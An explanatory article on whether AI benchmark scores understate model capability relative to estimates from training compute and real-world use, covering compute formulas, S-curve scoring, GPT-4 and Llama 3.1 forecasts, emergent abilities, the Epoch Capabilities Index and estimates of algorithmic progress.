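# Do benchmarks understate AI capability compared with estimates from training compute and real use?

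## What the three kinds of estimate measure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The trained model can answer questions, write software or, with the right tools, work through a task of many steps. Firms that buy models, governments that regulate them and people who forecast future ones want to know how capable they are, but capability can't be measured directly. People infer it from test scores, from the amount of computation used in training, or from what the model achieves in use. These inferences often conflict, and researchers disagree about whether tests understate or overstate what models can do.

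A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a benchmark-based estimate is a judgement of capability based on the scores. It measures something fairly narrow, a model's score under one test protocol. The protocol fixes the questions, the prompt, how long the model may work, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and submits its answers. A model's score can change with the protocol. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and warn that test protocols often differ from the set-ups in which companies deploy their products.

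A compute-based estimate is a judgement of a model's capability based on the amount of computation used to train it, sometimes adjusted for better algorithms. The expected capability is roughly that of earlier models trained with a similar amount. Regulators can make such an estimate without running the model, which helps explain its appeal to them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend limits of this sort as a first filter, partly because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. They also call training compute an imperfect proxy and would not use it alone to decide what a developer must do.

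A usage-based estimate is a judgement of capability based on records of deployment, such as logs, trials with workers, or finished output. It measures the results people get at work, which depend on the user and the employer's routines as well as the model. The estimate can therefore change even when the model doesn't. A programmer with six months of practice may get more out of the same assistant than one who installed it yesterday. If a programmer saves two hours of typing but spends them checking the code, the job feels different but the same amount of software ships, so a count of finished output would show no gain.

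### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference between this total and a chip's speed with the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate total training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% for language models.

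The other method needs only the size of the model and of its training data. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, and this forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, so 4 more. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, and over a whole run:

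training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidance, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is the Commission's figure. The rule works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, only the active parameters count.

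The rule also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another and requires more computation as the text gets longer. This omission matters little in ordinary cases. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

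Missing information causes more error than the formula does. Developers seldom report training compute, so outsiders guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods agreed to within a factor of two, even with some inputs guessed. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so a factor of two amounted to only roughly six months of growth.

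Deciding which computation to include is harder. Heim and Koessler estimate that work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples, can improve a model by up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. The fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as the main run, so it barely changes a count of operations. By 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that the link between the main run and capability had weakened further, partly because of training data written by other models and models that reason at length before they answer.

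### Test-time compute and time horizons

Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses while working on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. At 2 operations per parameter for a forward pass, again leaving out attention, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A million tokens on one task would take about 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 1/47,000,000 of the model's training compute.

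So one long attempt uses almost no compute compared with training, yet it can change the result considerably. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) treat it as an established regularity that success on benchmark tasks rises when models can reason for longer. Evaluators have to set a limit, called the token budget, on how many tokens a model can use on one task. The same trained model may score differently at every budget even though its training compute is fixed, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger budgets support this.

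A time horizon expresses test results in a more familiar unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock, the model attempts the same tasks, and a fitted curve relates its success to the human time:

chance of success = σ(b(log h − log t))

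Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals one half at x = 0. If h is one hour and b is 1 (using natural logarithms), the model succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is fifteen minutes.

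The hours in a time horizon measure how long the tasks take people. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in three minutes, and its horizon doesn't imply that it can run unattended for an hour. Although it is expressed in hours, a time horizon is still a benchmark-based estimate, because it comes from a fixed set of test tasks.

### From capability to score

The same S-shaped function links capability to an ordinary percentage score:

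score = g + (c − g) × σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The floor g is the score expected from guessing alone, which is 25% on questions with four options. The ceiling c is the highest attainable score, which is below 100% if some official answers are wrong. The slope a is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty. When C equals D, the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. Ho and colleagues fit a simpler version with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and mention that guessing and faulty questions can cause departures from it.

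Take a benchmark with g = 25%, c = 90%, a = 3 and D = 2, and four models whose capabilities are one unit apart.

| Capability C | a(C − D) | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 28.1% | |
| 2 | 0 | 57.5% | 29.4 points |
| 3 | 3 | 86.9% | 29.4 points |
| 4 | 6 | 89.8% | 2.9 points |

The last step in capability is as large as the others but adds a tenth of the points. On a test of 200 questions, that gain may not even be detectable, because chance alone gives the difference between the last two scores a standard error of about 3.2 points (treating the two sets of answers as independent), which is more than the difference itself. The test is then saturated, meaning that the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Tests can also hide differences between models at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first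 two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was substantially more capable.

Estimating capability from a score on this curve requires a value for the ceiling, and a wrong value can cause large errors. If an analyst assumes a ceiling of 100% when the true ceiling is 90%, they will estimate the capabilities of the models at C = 3 and C = 4 as about 2.52 and 2.62. Both estimates are too low, and the difference between the models shrinks from 1 to about 0.1.

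Faulty answer keys are a common and long-standing problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) documents wrong labels in all ten test sets it examined, including ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition. Such errors lower the score that a fully accurate model can get, and they can also distort rankings. On the ImageNet pictures whose labels human checkers agreed to correct, models that had done better against the old labels tended to do worse against the new ones, perhaps because some models had learned the answer key's mistakes.

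Fogelson and colleagues give a decent argument for expecting an S-shaped curve. They consider an answer that needs T tokens, all of which must be right. If the chance of getting a token right is e⁻ᴸ, where L is the model's average prediction error (its loss), the chance of a correct answer is e⁻ᴸᵀ. Loss falls as a power of training compute, so accuracy traces an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. The argument depends on tokens being independent and on any single error making the answer wrong, which is not always true of real tasks. Still, it explains why the last few percentage points take so much compute. Near 100% accuracy, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving it means halving the loss, which by their figures takes about 90 times the training compute. Going from 90% to 95% would take one such increase, and going from 95% to 97.5% would take another.

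A model's benchmark score can plateau because of how the model was trained, as well as because of flaws in the test. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the pass rate of models in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The pass rate is measured on 1,000 prompts held out from training, with 16 attempts at each, and the curve includes an estimate of the level that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. If a model's score stops rising at 85%, the cause may be bad questions or the limits of its training method, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

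### Putting two estimates on one scale

Suppose a model scores 57.5% on a test, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and lets a group of programmers finish their work 10% sooner. These numbers can't be compared directly because they have no common unit. A benchmark understates capability compared with another estimate if it gives a lower value once both are on the same scale, though the lower estimate may still be the right one.

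One way to get a common scale is to plot earlier models' scores against their training compute, fit a line or curve, and use it to predict a new model's score from its compute. Another is to convert the new model's score into the training compute that earlier models would have needed to match it. A third is to convert both the score and the compute into units of C. Usage is harder to convert because there is no standard method, so someone has to decide how much capability a 10% saving of time represents.

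The size of a gap depends heavily on the scale. In the example above, if compute predicts C = 4 and the model performs at C = 3, the model falls short of the prediction by one unit, or 2.9 points on the test. If compute predicts C = 3 and the model performs at C = 2, the shortfall is still one unit, but it is 29.4 points on the test. Reported shortfalls of three points and thirty points can therefore reflect equal differences in capability.

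C also depends on choices, so we can't treat it as the true scale and points as a distortion of it. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit of their scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande. That choice is harmless, like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The shape of the curve is a more serious choice. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit their 1,324 scores about as well as the S-curve did (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the S-curve), so the data don't show which is right. On the straight line, a rise from 85% to 95% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, but on the S-curve it is about three times as large.

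The direction of a gap depends less on the choice of curve than its size does, because any curve that rises with capability places a higher score on the same test above a lower one. But the direction still depends on which earlier models set the expectation. A model can score above a line drawn through earlier models from 2023 and below one drawn through those from 2025.

Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on training compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero on any score with a maximum. On a scale proportional to the logarithm of compute, the gap keeps widening. In their example, a software engineer who wants short pieces of code to be right, and checks them every few hours, will find it harder and harder to tell the models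 apart. An engineer who wants the longest task that a model can finish at a tolerable error rate will keep noticing the difference. The choice of scale therefore depends partly on what the user values, which more test data will not determine.

### What a fair comparison assumes

Even when two estimates use the same scale, the gap between them shows only the difference between their errors. If a benchmark and a compute-based estimate are both one unit too low, they agree but are both wrong. An analyst can treat a gap as evidence about one of the estimates only if six assumptions hold, or if the analyst at least knows which of them failed.

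- Full elicitation: if testers use weak prompts, poor tools or too small a token budget, they fail to draw out what the model can do, and the benchmark-based estimate comes out too low.
- Sound answer keys: if the key marks correct answers as wrong, the benchmark-based estimate comes out too low.
- Unseen questions: if the test's questions or answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the benchmark-based estimate comes out too high.
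- Representative tasks: if the test's tasks are tidier than real work, the benchmark-based estimate comes out too high as a guide to that work, and if they are harder than most of it, too low.
- Known compute: if outsiders miss part of the training, the compute-based estimate comes out too low, and if they overcount, too high.
- Stable algorithms: if developers have found better training methods since the earlier models that set the expectation, the compute-based estimate comes out too low, because each operation now buys more capability.

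## GPT-4 and Llama 3.1: benchmark scores predicted from training compute

A developer can train a series of small models, measure how their results improve with training compute, and predict how a much larger model will score before training it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Meta did it for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Newer models are far ahead of both, and developers train them differently, but these are still the clearest cases in which a developer predicted a score from compute and then measured it. They are also unusually well controlled, because each developer knew how much compute it had used and changed little in its methods between the small models and the large one.

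### GPT-4: loss and code

OpenAI had a practical reason to forecast. A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so the team wanted training methods whose results at small scale would carry over. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's loss, its average prediction error, on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The team fitted a curve to models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute:

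L(F) = aFᵇ + c

F is training compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The team made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and reports that the forecast predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". The evidence is a chart on which GPT-4's final loss falls on the fitted curve.

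A loss figure doesn't tell anyone what the model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. Averaged over a group of problems, it approximately followed

−mean log(pass rate) = αF⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.2 and a small model's typical pass rate (its geometric mean) is 13.5%, which makes the left side 2. A thousandfold increase in compute divides that by about 4, to 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises to about 60%.

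OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. A curve fitted to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute predicted its performance on the third-easiest group very accurately. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The formula may partly explain this, since it implies that the pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows, and a few badly specified problems would prevent that.

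The omission of the hardest problems matters more. Small models solve them so rarely that estimating their pass rates would take an enormous number of attempts. But a buyer or a regulator mostly wants to know whether a larger model will do things that smaller ones can't, and this method is little help in predicting that. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval overall, and OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

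Extrapolating from earlier models would have underestimated GPT-4's score on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was wise when luck made the outcome misleading. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Earlier models had scored lower on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gives the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

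Outsiders could not have made any of these forecasts, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret and showed compute in its charts only relative to GPT-4's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range.

### Llama 3.1: from compute to likelihood to accuracy

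*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted benchmark accuracy in two steps. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and used the results to find the best trade-off between model size and amount of training text at each budget. For the models with the best trade-off, it first related training compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer on a benchmark question. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that probability.

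Predicting likelihood first helps because likelihood can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 5% to 20%, but still assigns 40% to a wrong answer. It gets the question wrong both times, but the negative log-likelihood, which Meta used, falls from 3.0 to 1.6, so the improvement can show up in the first step.

For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. These were trained on different data and split text into tokens differently, so the forecast wasn't based only on models built the same way. The first step extrapolated further, from 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 3,800 that Meta rounds to four orders of magnitude.

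Meta reports that its forecast from training compute "only slightly underestimates" the 405B model's final result on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. It plots the predicted accuracy but doesn't give the number. Its main results list 96.1% (±1.1 points) for the model before fine-tuning, though that score may come from a different test format than the forecast.

A small error in points is also less impressive when scores are this close to the maximum. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 92.9% on the same test with about a fifth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. A forecast in this range could therefore be wrong by a factor of five in compute and miss the score by only about three points.

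### Averages and single tasks

Both developers chose which forecasts to publish and had a commercial reason to leave out failed ones. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) is a more independent test. Owen used results from eleven model architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute, on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. When he extrapolated the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset, to models with ten times more compute, the forecasts missed by 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average miss was 18 points, which was still better than chance. Averages are easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others.

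Scores on individual benchmarks can still show a trend with training compute when enough models are compared. Epoch AI plotted the scores of many developers' models against their estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored close to what guessing would give, and some scored lower because they misinterpreted the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems, the rise was about 17 points per tenfold increase, but scores were much more scattered around the trend.

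A slope like this describes the trend across many models and can be badly wrong for any one of them. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the training compute. Epoch attributes the advantage of newer models to better algorithms.

Even models of the same size from one developer can score very differently. Epoch lists the same training compute, 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which were released three months apart. They scored 22% and 39% on MATH Level 5, a difference as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch ran the two with different sampling settings, which may explain some of the difference. Meta also used the 405B model to improve its smaller models during fine-tuning after the main training run, which barely affects a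 count of training compute.

The trend also leaves out models for which Epoch has no compute estimates, and by late 2024 these included many of the best. For example, two early versions of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 68% and 81% on MATH Level 5, against 45% for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The flat stretch below 10²⁴ FLOP on GPQA Diamond illustrates a wider problem. A forecaster who has scores only from smaller models may predict no improvement where larger models do much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their charts, performance stays near the level of guessing up to some amount of compute, then rises well above that level. GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP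 could do almost no three-digit addition and subtraction or two-digit multiplication. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

People have wrongly taken chance-level scores as a sign that a model's design might be at fault. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

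Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, a task might have ten steps that must all be right, and every tenfold increase in compute might add ten percentage points to a model's accuracy on each step. If errors on different steps are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

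| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Accuracy on one step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

The first two increases in compute add less than three points to the task score, and the last two add 32. A small test can hide the early gains. On 100 such tasks, the model with 60% accuracy per step has a 55% chance of completing none, so it would probably look as incapable as the model below it. The Decoder quotes Schaeffer and colleagues as saying that too little test data makes smaller models "appear wholly unable to perform the task".

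Here the benchmark understates the gains from training compute, because the models improve while the score barely changes. But for someone who needs all ten steps done correctly, the models' usefulness does rise suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They examined six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss on the correct answers fell at small scales, where the scores were still close to random. But they considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a chain of correct steps, and because a smoother metric doesn't predict the scale at which the score will start to rise.

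In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks an ability appears only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, even when the metric is continuous. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in scores but not others. One sign of the remaining jumps is that training runs which differ only in their random starting point can produce two separate clusters of scores, in which case a forecast of the average would describe neither cluster.

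### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested such predictions more systematically, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had an irregular trend in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. Some irregularity may come from the experiments themselves. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models in it were too similar.

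Better results have come from narrower tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, with an average error below 3 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The fit leaves out runs that score near chance, where emergence makes accuracy hard to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses substitute measures from early in training to forecast accuracy after about 18 times more compute. For tasks with written answers, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that pass rates can be forecast from compute only if the fitted models are within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute. OpenAI and Meta made forecasts across factors of 1,000 or more, so the newer work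 has made forecasts easier to check but has not extended their range.

Researchers have made more progress on when to expect such forecasts to succeed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of the field, cites evidence that models with equal loss have similar capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even when they differ in size or architecture. Models trained on different data can have equal loss but different capabilities. This is consistent with the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 forecasts, in which most or all of the models used for the fit shared a training recipe with the target model.

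Compute can predict a score closely when a developer forecasts its own next model on a test where its small models already have some success. GPT-4 fell short of its forecast on the easiest coding problems, while Llama 3.1 slightly beat its own, so these cases give no reason to think that scores generally fall below compute-based forecasts. Forecasts are much less accurate for a single task and an unfamiliar model. Owen's forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute typically miss by 18 points, more than the 12 points that such an increase adds on GPQA Diamond. If a new model scores 15 points below what its compute suggests on one benchmark, the gap could easily be ordinary forecasting error.

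## The Epoch Capabilities Index set against training compute

Forecasts for a single benchmark miss by so much partly because every test has its own quirks. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Some of the quirks should cancel out, which should make the comparison with training compute steadier. The method comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues, three of whom work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research.

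### From 1,324 scores to one scale

Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the 6,802 possible scores are missing. They assume that each score follows the simpler form of the S-shaped curve described earlier.

The unknowns are a capability C for each of the 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of the 38 benchmarks, 255 numbers in total. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, calculates the scores implied by these values, and keeps adjusting the values to reduce the squared differences from the real scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Without the fixed values for WinoGrande, many different sets of numbers would fit equally well.

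Two models can be placed on the same scale without taking the same test if other models link them. Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0, and both it and a harder test have a slope of 1. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model Y scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2, and 27% on the harder test, which puts that test's difficulty at 3. Model Z takes only the harder test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. X and Z are therefore four units apart, although they share no test. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the fit needs a lot of overlap, and Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

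The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so it does not assume either of the trends Ho and colleagues found. The best models' capability rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and capability plotted against the logarithm of compute forms a roughly straight line. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, is at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One unit on the original scale then equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference.

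Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really describe a model's capability, and that they chose one for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The problem also affects newer models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so the overall index would mislead a software company choosing between the two.

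The test settings also differ. Epoch AI ran five of the 38 benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but the other scores come from outside sources, which often used different prompts and tools for different models. Where a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest. This probably raises the scores of popular models a little, since more people have tried to get high scores from them.

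### Adding training compute

To connect capability with training compute F, Ho and colleagues use a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The intercept b is higher for a model whose developer got more capability from the same amount of compute. If two models have the same capability, then k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂, and rearranging gives

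F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k)

So a rise in b can be converted into a saving of compute only once k is known. Ho and colleagues estimate k within families of models that share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Developers increased compute and improved their methods over the same years, so an estimate from all models together would attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute. There was enough data for three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units.

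They then hold k at that value, calculate b for the other models with known compute, and find that b rises by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9 a year, which they round to 6×. GPT-4 scores 1.60, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On these figures, a developer one year later could match GPT-4 with about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or use the original amount and reach about 1.90.

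The 6× figure is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50× across the three families. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If k is smaller, growth in compute explains less of the yearly gain in capability, which leaves more for b, and each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute. A rough reconstruction shows both effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, so compute can account for k × ln 5 of the 0.55 units.

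| Source of k | k | Gain from 5× more compute | Left over | Implied yearly saving | Saving reported by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3× | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 4× | 5× |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5× | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20× | 20× |

Including just four Llama 3.1 models raises the estimate from 4× or 5× to 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but couldn't find a strong reason to leave the family out. They considered whether Meta had trained the smaller models on a larger one's output, but as far as they knew, it hadn't. The 405B model did help the smaller models during fine-tuning, though, which raised their scores and would still flatten the line. Saturation could also flatten it, because the 405B model's capability may have been underestimated if it scored close to the maximum on some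 tests.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures the saving in training compute more directly. For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by about 60× a year, while the median slope implies 16×. Scher's overall judgement is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

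Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match a capability after someone has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output. A rate of 60× a year for followers therefore doesn't imply that a leading developer with fixed compute would advance that fast.

One critic thought the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely believed to have been inefficient. Scher removed them and still got 44× for the average and 16× for the median, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong. Other objections are stronger. The slopes for individual score levels range from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and some are based on only two or three models, which casts doubt on the method. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at benchmarks, or more leaked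 questions in their training data.

Another objection is that the method counts only training compute, while many newer models gain by reasoning at length before they answer. In Scher's own example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute. The newer model also wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Each token took less computation because the newer model uses far fewer parameters at a time, but part of the saving in training still depended on longer answers.

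Some estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work from 2024 that put the saving at 2–6× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3–4×, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure worked out from the falling price of using models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the *Rosetta Stone* paper, counts all training, including the stages after the main run, and says his number might be different on another day.

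| Estimate | Yearly saving of training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, k from the Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, cheapest models at each capability level | 10× | 2–400× |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI, overall judgement on catch-up | 20× | 2–200× |
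| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals, some are personal judgements and others are the spread across subsets of the data. The methods also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, nearly all the central estimates are well above 2×, and a several-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed seems much more likely than none.

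The equation also treats all progress as a rise in b, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents experiments that contradict this, comparing the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶, and would exceed 20,000× if the trend continued to 10²³. In the equation, an advantage that grows with scale is a change in k. Developers could then have made large gains in measured efficiency just by using an old invention at larger scales. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had too few models of known compute to test whether the saving depends on scale.

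### Why a shared bias leaves no gap

The compute-based estimate, k ln F + b, can't independently test whether the index understates a new model's capability, because k and b both come from C, and C comes from benchmark scores. For the models used to set b, the method makes the average gap between the estimate and the index zero, however wrong the benchmarks are, so that average is uninformative. A single model's distance above or below the line may still be informative about that model.

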